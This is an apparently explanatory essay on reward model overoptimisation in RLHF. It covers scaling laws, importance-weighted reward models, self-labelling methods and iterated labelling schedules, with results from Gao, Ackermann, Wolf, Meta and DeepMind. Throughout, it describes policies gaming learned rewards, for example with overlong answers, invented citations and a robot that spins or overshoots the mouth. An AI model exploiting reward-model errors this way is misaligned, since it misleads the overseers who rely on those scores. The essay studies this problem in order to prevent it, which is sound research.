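If quality and error vary equally, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average.

A reward model's errors tend to be larger on kinds of response with few labels, so selecting more strongly for high scores brings in more of those responses. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error that averages zero, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every kind of response. The error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the 90% of a policy's responses that are familiar, and 1 for the 10% that are unfamiliar. Unfamiliar responses then make up 54% of those that score above 3 and 86% of those that score above 4, even though they are no better on average. At a score of exactly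 3, the average quality is 2.9 for familiar responses and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones.

A reward model could avoid this by moving its scores towards the average wherever it had few labels. In the example, it would halve the scores of unfamiliar responses, and a high score would then mean the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. But the usual training loss measures only how well the model ranks the labelled pairs, so it doesn't ensure that scores for unfamiliar responses are moved towards the average.

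### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses at each stage of training, and asking people to rate them all would be expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

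They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In both cases the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

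$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods. In each formula, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how fast overoptimisation reduces it. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. It falls to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$ and at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

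Independent errors of the kind in the first formula can't explain the fall, because the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the smaller model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long.

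Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't change it. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

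These 2022 experiments used a gold reward model in place of human judges. If it makes some of the same mistakes as the smaller models, the measured gap will be smaller than the gap between the smaller models and people. The general pattern has also appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

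### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simple model. Every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that diverges by at most $K$ nats from its starting point, the average gain in quality is at most

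$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit, $K$, applies even if the reward model is perfect, because staying close to its starting point limits how selective a policy can become. The second comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the labels carry no information about the rest, whose expected quality is therefore average. At best, training finds the best labelled response that suits the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, diverging further brings no benefit. Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same exponential relation between divergence and sample size for importance sampling.

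In this model, going past the limit neither improves responses nor makes them worse. The reward model scores each response at its expected quality given the labels, so responses without labels get an average score and reinforcement learning never favours them. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves can happen only if the reward model gives some unfamiliar responses higher scores than the labels justify.

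Aouad and colleagues tested their rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports logarithmic growth but does not establish its exact form. The researchers used best-of-$n$ and reweighted sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

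If the rule holds, extra labels of the same kind add little. With $p = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit takes over at about 13 nats, and doubling the comparisons raises the largest possible gain by only 2.6%. The rule accounts for generalisation only through $p$, which allows labels for one prompt to be useful for another. A real reward model can also benefit from generalising between similar responses.

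### Accurate reward models can produce bad policies

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a good result on this test isn't enough. As Ackermann and colleagues summarise the argument, once the distribution shifts, a reward model with a small training error can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that it earns much less true reward than the best possible policy.

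Suppose a reward model correctly gives ordinary responses a reward of 0, but gives 10 to one bad response whose true reward is −5. If the reference policy, which also wrote the labelled responses, has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad response, the reward model's average absolute error is 0.000015. No realistic test would detect this error. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{20}$, or about 490 million. The trained policy then produces it 99.8% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0 to about −5.

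The labels could not have revealed the reward model's error here. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with less extreme errors. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used 52,326 comparisons labelled according to a known true reward. The reward models were accurate on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

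| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

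In the feeding task, the true reward depended on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the labelled attempts, the robot approached from the front, where that distance matches the signed difference between the two positions. The reward model learned the signed difference, so its score keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the patient's head. The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its reward model had correctly ranked folding the arm below reaching the target, but it gave folding a high score when the robot also spun.

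Feature overlap fails here because the labelled attempts hardly ever separated distance from signed difference. Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input improved the reaching policy a lot and kept it closer to the labelled data. This is harder to do with text, because developers don't know all the relevant features.

### Two best-fitting reward models

Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimisation as a statistical problem that would remain even with unlimited labels. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta)$ be a reward model's expected loss on pairs written by the policy that produced the labelled data, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ its expected loss on pairs from the current policy. Each has its own minimiser:

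$$\theta^\circ = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

As the number of labels grows, ordinary training approaches the performance of $\theta^\circ$. The best parameters for scoring the current policy's responses are $\theta^*$, and by definition $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)$. The two losses are equal when training begins, because the current policy is still the one that produced the labelled responses, but they generally differ from the first update on. Ordinary reward modelling is therefore statistically inconsistent, meaning that it does not approach the right answer as the data grow. The policy updates are inconsistent too, because they depend on the reward model's scores.

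This argument requires both drift and a misspecified reward model, meaning one that cannot represent the true human reward for any choice of $\theta$. Suppose the true reward of an answer depends only on its length $t$, in hundreds of words, as $8t - t^2$, which peaks at 400 words. The old policy mostly wrote answers of 100 to 300 words and very occasionally longer ones, while the new policy writes answers of 500 to 700 words. If the reward model can only be linear in $t$, the best fit to the old answers slopes up and the best fit to the new ones slopes down. More labels from the old policy only make the upward slope more certain, so the reward model still ranks the new answers in exactly the wrong order.

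If the reward model can also include a $t^2$ term, it can learn the true curve from the old answers alone. The true reward then minimises both losses, so drift creates no inconsistency. Drift may still make the model's predictions less precise, since a small error in a curve fitted to answers of 100 to 300 words grows at 700. Large reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but it's unclear whether any of them can represent what people want. Ackermann and colleagues assume that they generally can't.

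Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, gives each labelled pair an importance weight:

$$w(x, y_c, y_r) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The full weight would also include the probability of the prompt and the probability that a rater prefers $y_c$, but both cancel if prompts and preferences stay the same. Multiplying each pair's loss by $w$ makes the expected loss equal to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$. In the example, the few long answers written by the old policy would get large weights, which would turn the line downwards.

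Let $\tilde\theta$ be the reward model that minimises the weighted loss on $N$ labelled pairs. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the reward model could fit random noise in a dataset of size $N$. Both terms shrink as $N$ grows, so the corrected estimate is consistent. Both also grow in proportion to $W$, and if $W$ doubles, keeping the second term constant takes four times as many labels.

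If rewards lie between −5 and 5, $C$ is about 10. With the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used in their language experiments, $\delta = 0.05$ and $W = 1$, the second term is about 0.05. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is informative. Once $W$ reaches 14, the second term alone exceeds 0.69, and the bound no longer guarantees that the reward model does better than random guessing. A new policy easily passes this point. If it makes each token of two 100-token responses 2% more likely, the weight of the pair is about 52.

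The bound is also relative to $\theta^*$, the best reward model of its kind, which may be poor. As Ackermann and colleagues point out, correcting the reward model doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

### What the correction achieved in practice

Refitting the reward model after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy on 100,000 samples, refit the reward model to the original labels with new weights, then continue training. At each stage they also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and reset the value function, which estimates the expected reward during training.

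In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a deliberately small reward model, training with the exact weights came close to the best policy in three stages, while ordinary training stalled. The researchers then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer chatbot requests. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against reference responses. Ordinary training used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the largest model, which used GRPO, a similar algorithm.

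| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for ordinary training and 1.7 for the corrected method. The other rows come from single runs. The corrected method also raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model.

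The full method clearly improves on ordinary training, but it changes several things at once. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on summaries with Pythia 1B, using one run for each version.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
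| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference does not correct the reward model, yet it accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and the full method. It lets the policy move further from its starting point. The gold score improved as a result, which suggests that the original reward model was still useful beyond the point where the penalty had held the policy back. Weakening the penalty also improved PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

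That leaves 4.2 points for everything else, including the importance weights. The weights can account for little of that, because they are almost equal in the language experiments. Exact weights would vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the loss, so Ackermann and colleagues flatten them in two ways. First, they compare the new policy's distribution with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps every weight at 10. Then they raise each weight to the power of 0.001, which reduces the largest possible weight to $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that is $e^{40}$ times less likely under the new policy still gets 96% of its normal weight. The reward model is therefore trained on nearly the same loss as it would be without the weights, and the error bound for exact weights doesn't apply.

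If the correction caused the gain, we would expect weaker flattening to help, at least until noise outweighed the benefit. Without the mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, with no clear trend. All four beat PPO's 64.4% in that comparison. One missing test is to refit the reward model in the same way but with equal weights. Even if the weights had no effect, a refitted reward model could have somewhat different errors from the first, so the policy might lose some of the score it had gained by exploiting the old errors.

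Even exact weights would add no information about human preferences, because they only change how much each existing judgement counts. That helps if a few relevant judgements are mixed in with many irrelevant ones, but not if raters never saw the kind of response in question.

### Reward models that label their own data

Other methods update the reward model on the policy's new responses without asking anyone to judge them. Ackermann and colleagues tested one that groups a policy's answers by meaning and treats an answer from the largest group as better than one from outside it. This relies on people preferring the answer the policy gives most often. On summaries with Pythia 1B, the method had an average win rate of 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied by almost 10 points between runs.

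*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes text. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The method labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one and updates a small part of the reward model on that pair. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

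With Llama 3 8B as the policy, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark with an AI judge, from 28.4% to 34.5%. With a smaller model writing summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise reduced the AlpacaEval result to 25.4%. Huang and colleagues also found that two responses tend to have more similar hidden states when they have the same preference label, especially in the deeper layers.

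Hidden states may therefore give the reward model better features, which help it apply existing judgements to new responses. Neither the hidden states nor the self-made labels contain new judgements, and the labels were unreliable when used without hidden states. When Huang and colleagues updated only the reward model's final scoring layer in this way, the AlpacaEval result improved to 31.0%, but the result on summaries fell to 66.9%, well below the result with a fixed reward model. The full method raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. But those comparisons came from an existing dataset, so they don't show whether accuracy improved on the new policy's responses.

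*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses self-made labels more selectively. Its reward model also learns to predict its own average score for each prompt. The method discards responses that score close to the predicted average, then trains the reward model to raise the scores of the remaining responses above it and lower the scores of those below it. Average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with the stronger of two policies and to 76.7% with the weaker one. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, as Huang and colleagues do, left average accuracy at about 76%. Another variant, which replaced the learned prediction with the average score of the sampled responses, reduced accuracy to about 69%.

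Wang and colleagues argue that the gain comes from training the policy, because this uncovers responses that the reward model misjudges, and those responses make good training data. They support this with a lemma, but the lemma assumes the main step, that training the policy increases the reward model's average squared error. Their experiments offer some evidence, since accuracy reached only 76.5% when they kept the stronger policy fixed.

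Even if training uncovers these responses, the reward model has to label them itself. If it gives a high score to an answer with invented citations, that answer would pass the filter and training would raise its score further. The filter makes this worse in one respect, because it removes uncertain cases and keeps confident mistakes. The reward model can correct such a mistake only if what it learns from other responses happens to carry over. The benchmark results are consistent with this limit. Accuracy rose by more than 2 points on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to stylistic bias, but hardly changed on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human votes (from 68.4% to 68.6% with one policy and to 67.5% with the other).

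### Comparing new responses with demonstrations

Demonstrations, which are examples of good answers, provide information from outside the reward model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's own answers. The more an answer resembles a demonstration, the higher its reward. The classifier uses only eight features, including length, topic, and another AI model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. As the policy changes, the paper refits the classifier to the policy's recent answers.

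They also tried fitting the classifier once and freezing it. In the initial data, longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations, so the frozen classifier rewarded length. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier ranked a demonstration above one of the policy's answers only 7.6% of the time. This is the length problem that Gao and colleagues described, in which a pattern that held in the initial data failed once the policy moved far enough.

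With regular refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Another AI model preferred the policy's answers to the original model's in 85.8% of comparisons, compared with 58.1% when the classifier was frozen. A policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations had won 79.0%, so reinforcement learning against the frozen classifier made it considerably worse. Removing length from the features worked about as well as refitting, with win rates of 83.7% for a frozen classifier and 84.6% for a refitted one. But that fix requires developers to know in advance which feature the policy will exploit.

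Refitting works here because the demonstrations contain information about the new answers that the frozen classifier lacked. A fixed set of 532-token demonstrations is enough to show that a 1,480-token answer is unusually long, even if nobody has judged an answer of that length. How much this reveals about human preferences depends on who wrote the demonstrations. In these experiments GPT-5.1 or DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them, so any human preferences reached the classifier through those models' training.

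Human-written demonstrations would provide more direct evidence, but the classifier would still penalise every difference from them. An answer that people would like better than any demonstration could therefore lose reward. The classifier may also give the same score to two answers that differ from the demonstrations by the same amount, even when people would strongly prefer one of them.

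## What collecting new labels in each round restores

In each round of iterated RLHF, raters compare responses from the latest policy, and developers fit a new reward model to the labels and train the policy again. Unlike the reweighting Ackermann and colleagues used, collecting new labels adds judgements about responses that no rater had seen before.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) made the original case for collecting new labels in each round. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a lack of data there. A policy trained to score highly produces responses in that range, so labelling its output supplies the missing data.

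One experiment tested the effect of new labels with two RLHF runs that used the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One run used only the original dataset. The other drew a third of its comparisons from that dataset, a third from responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and a third from policies that had already been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second run's policy. Because both runs used the same number of labels, the improvement came from which responses the raters had judged.

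Better responses are also harder to rank. The final reward model was 74% accurate on the original comparisons, 70% on the best-of-several ones and 67% on those from RLHF policies. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of responses a policy writes, so Bai and colleagues collected labels from several versions of the policy at once.

### Labels always come from the previous policy

In round $k$, the policy $\pi_{k-1}$ generates the responses that raters compare. The reward model fitted to those labels then scores responses from every policy on the way to $\pi_k$. Overlap is greatest when the policy resembles $\pi_{k-1}$ and shrinks as training continues.

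The earlier example shows the effect this lag can have. In that example, an answer of $t$ hundred words has a true reward of $8t - t^2$, which is highest at 400 words. Suppose the lengths of the policy's answers are normally distributed around a typical length, which starts at 200 words, with a standard deviation of 100 words. In each round the developer discards the old labels and fits a straight line to the new ones. If the labelled answers have a typical length of $m$ hundred words, the best line has a slope of $8 - 2m$. Training starts from the latest policy, and the KL penalty is measured from that policy. It changes the typical length by the slope divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds go as follows.

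| Round | Typical length when labelled | Slope | Typical length after training | Gain in score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 words | +4 | 600 words | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 600 words | −4 | 200 words | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 words | +4 | 600 words | 16 | 0 |

In every round, the average true reward rises from 11 to 15 as the policy passes 400 words, then falls back to 11. The reward model steers the policy correctly at first but wrongly after the halfway point of the round. By the end, the policy is 8 nats away from the one that wrote the labelled answers. The next labels reveal the mistake, but the new reward model makes the opposite one.

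Suppose that in round 2 the developer keeps the old labels, uses a reward model that can fit a curve, and restarts the policy from its initial version. The old labels show that longer answers are better at around 200 words, and the new ones show that shorter answers are better at around 600, so the reward model can place the peak in between. The policy settles at about 333 words, with an average true reward of 15.2. It stops short of 400 because the KL penalty keeps it closer to its starting point. The labels in round 3 then come from answers of about 333 words and confirm the curve, so the policy stays where it is and the lag disappears.

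Pooling the labels would not have fixed the straight line, which would have come out flat. Restarting the policy without the old labels would have been worse, because the reward model would have learned from 600-word answers that shorter is better, and training would have shortened the 200-word answers towards zero words.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects this behaviour to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's responses and refitting gives the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees that repeated refitting converges to such a model, but only if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause small changes in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't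 generally meet the second condition. In the straight-line example, $\beta$ determines how strongly the policy reacts. With $\beta = 2$, the policy would have reached 400 words in the first round and stayed there, while with $\beta$ below 1, the swings would grow from round to round.

The lag matters most for rare faults. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a fault, and the reward model scores such responses 5 points above the rest. If raters compare 1,000 pairs, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 responses has the fault. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the fault by $e^{10}$, so 69% of the new policy's responses have it. The next round of labels will contain more than a thousand examples and should correct the reward model. But if the developer releases the policy between rounds, users may see the fault before any rater does.

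### Repeated labelling at Meta

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) collected labels for more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of the model. They warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new policy's responses, so they gathered fresh labels from the latest version before each new round of tuning. Anthropic followed a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

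The Llama 2 team trained the third version of the model on only the best responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. These responses were examples for the policy to imitate, not labels for the reward model, but the remedy was the same as pooling labels.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the lag. It describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each reward model started from a language model with 70 billion parameters and was trained on all the labels collected by then. The table shows how accurately each reward model predicted annotators' choices between replies in existing conversations. The columns are batches of labels from late 2024.

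| Labels used up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy on a batch was between 55% and 62% before it had trained on that batch, and between 71.5% and 75.4% afterwards. When annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy was 50% to 55% before training, barely better than guessing, and 61% to 67% afterwards. Accuracy on old batches stayed about the same or rose slightly as new ones arrived, which is what pooling should achieve. Besides the policy, users' conversations also changed between batches, and Meta added features such as image generation, so the table measures the combined effect of these changes.

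Version 12 shows the effect of training too far in a single round. A reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, while successful versions usually won 50% to 65%. Yet engagement depth, a measure of how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Its win rate on conversations collected inside the company had been only 43.7%, which was a warning sign. Nie and colleagues then kept win rates below 65%, aiming for 60%, and engagement began to rise again. The cap limits how far the policy can move from the labelled responses before new labels arrive.

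Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than with older versions, also raised engagement depth by 10.6%. In a long chat, much of the prompt consists of the policy's own earlier replies, so the prompts change as the policy changes.

### Four rounds with a simulated rater

A company can't easily rerun its product history with different choices, but Wolf and colleagues could do so in a small simulation. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

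1. The previous round's policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the pairs.
2. The developer combines the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or discards the earlier ones, and trains a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint.
3. The developer chooses whether to use this reward model alone or to combine it with earlier ones.
4. The developer chooses a starting policy and trains it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

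Steps 2, 3 and 4 each involve a design choice. The researchers could keep only the latest 1,000 labels, pool the labels from all rounds, or sample from all rounds while keeping the total constant. The reward could come from the latest reward model, the average or minimum of all the models' scores, or a single model with averaged parameters. The policy could start from its initial version, the latest policy, or a point between the latest policy and that policy's own starting point. The researchers ran nearly every combination they tested with eight random seeds and measured gold scores on 2,000 unseen instructions.

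Pooling all the labels and restarting from the initial policy was the most robust combination, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round under this design. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design.

With labels from the initial policy only, gold scores collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of divergence from that policy. Reweighting the labels at that distance would require roughly $10^{87}$ responses, so the reward model was relying entirely on extrapolation. All the iterated versions that restarted from the initial policy kept positive gold scores at high divergences, because their labels included responses from policies that had already moved far from it.

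The lag is visible within rounds too. Wolf and colleagues put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on the same scale and compared their distributions. The two distributions came closer together as the policy being trained approached the policy that wrote the most recently labelled responses, then moved apart as it went past that policy. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first. Comparing only average scores can miss such a mismatch among the highest-scoring responses.

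Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Much of this advantage probably came from having more labels. By the fourth round the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the dataset sampled from all rounds and the one with only the latest labels had 1,000 each. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learn little from fewer than about 2,000. Pooling also keeps overlap that discarding old labels would remove, because a restarted policy passes again through regions that earlier policies covered. But this can't be the main reason pooling did best, since sampling from all rounds also covers those regions and did only slightly better than keeping the latest labels alone.

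The experiment by Bai and colleagues isolates the effect of coverage better, because its two datasets were the same size, and both were far above that minimum. Pooling old and new labels also requires that people would still give the old labels today.

Combining reward models was not a good substitute for pooling the labels. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone. Each older model was trained only on its own round's responses, so the average includes scores that are unreliable for newer responses. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either the average or the minimum score came close to pooling by the fourth round. Larger reward models may be more accurate on responses unlike those they were trained on.

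New labels add less once the reward model is roughly right about the responses a policy can reach, because the next policy ends up near the last one and its labels mostly repeat the old ones. In the length example, this happened in round 3. Restarting each round from the initial policy also limits the gains, because each policy has only one round to make all its changes.

Starting each round from the latest policy avoids that limit, but these policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold scores never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When rounds started from an intermediate point, performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

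Such policies didn't recover even though the newest labels came from the responses they were writing. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after long training. If every answer contains invented citations, raters never get to choose an answer without them. The labels then overlap perfectly with the current policy but contain no comparison that would train it to stop inventing them. Restarting from the initial policy restores the missing variety. Raters could also compare the new responses with older or human-written ones.

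We should be careful about applying these results to commercial systems. The policy was tiny by current standards, and the KL penalty was so weak that the policy drifted much further in a round than Meta's cap would probably allow. Several designs already looked better with the larger of the two reward model sizes. The simulated rater also had one fixed set of tastes, whereas human raters disagree with each other and may be fooled by a policy that has learned to sound convincing.

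### When refitting reinforces an error

In the straight-line example, each refit replaced one mistake with another. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that iteration can also entrench mistakes. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's current responses determine what the next reward model learns. They show that accounting for this effect means maximising the current score plus a term for how labelling a response would change later scores. In their account, training without this term pushes the policy towards the reward model's blind spots, and the labels on the resulting responses can strengthen the errors there.

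Their remedy adds an estimate of the missing term. In its simplest form, this is the change in a response's score between the last two reward models:

$$r_{\phi_t}(x,y) - r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$$

If the last refit lowered a response's score, the reward model had probably overrated that response, and later refits may lower the score further. The policy therefore receives less reward for such responses.

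In a test with ten-dimensional actions and a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary iterated training first approached the best action and then drifted away. The reward model was trained on only the latest 50 labels, and each round added five, so labels dropped out after ten rounds. This collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and larger reward models improved ordinary training substantially.

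The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy against a reward model in which only the last layer could change. On 817 questions that test truthfulness, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy 242 times and the ordinary one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version with access to the simulated rater's true preferences won 440 to 256, but developers have no such access to real raters' preferences.

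Other theoretical work is more favourable to iteration. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* is a 2026 paper on methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It argues that if each batch of labels is large enough, every update gives the next batch better coverage of the best policy, so the next update has less error. This guarantee doesn't apply when the batches are too small.

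### New labels after every 64 prompts

Labelling more often can also shorten the lag. The frequency needed depends on how quickly the policy leaves the labelled region. *CoRe* (2026) reports that a video generator left this region within a few hundred updates when trained against a reward model that scores the generator's internal representations. Repeated labelling and retraining can't keep up with a policy that changes this quickly.

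In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several labelling schedules. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters as the policy and simulated the raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Offline RLHF collected all its labels from the initial policy. Periodic RLHF stopped after every 25,600 labels, refitted the reward model to all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy. Wolf and colleagues had found this design the most robust. Online RLHF collected one label on each of 64 prompts, made a small update to the reward model and then to the policy, and repeated.

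The online schedule collects fresh labels 400 times as often as the periodic one, so the reward model only has to score policies a step or two away from the one that wrote the latest responses. Raters also see a growing fault much sooner. With two responses to each of 64 prompts, a batch will contain one example on average once the fault appears in 1 response in 128, long before most responses have it. Short periods are impractical for periodic RLHF because it trains new models from scratch in every round, which the online method avoids.

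Fresh labels alone did not make training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They fix this by adding a small constant, $\epsilon$, to the training signal. For example, if the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the signals for the two are normally +0.2 and −0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training on balance makes the sampled responses more likely. Lowering the learning rate also delayed tanking but gave worse results.

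The best version also selected which responses to label. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimated how raters would judge each pair. The method then collected a label for the pair on which these estimates differed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

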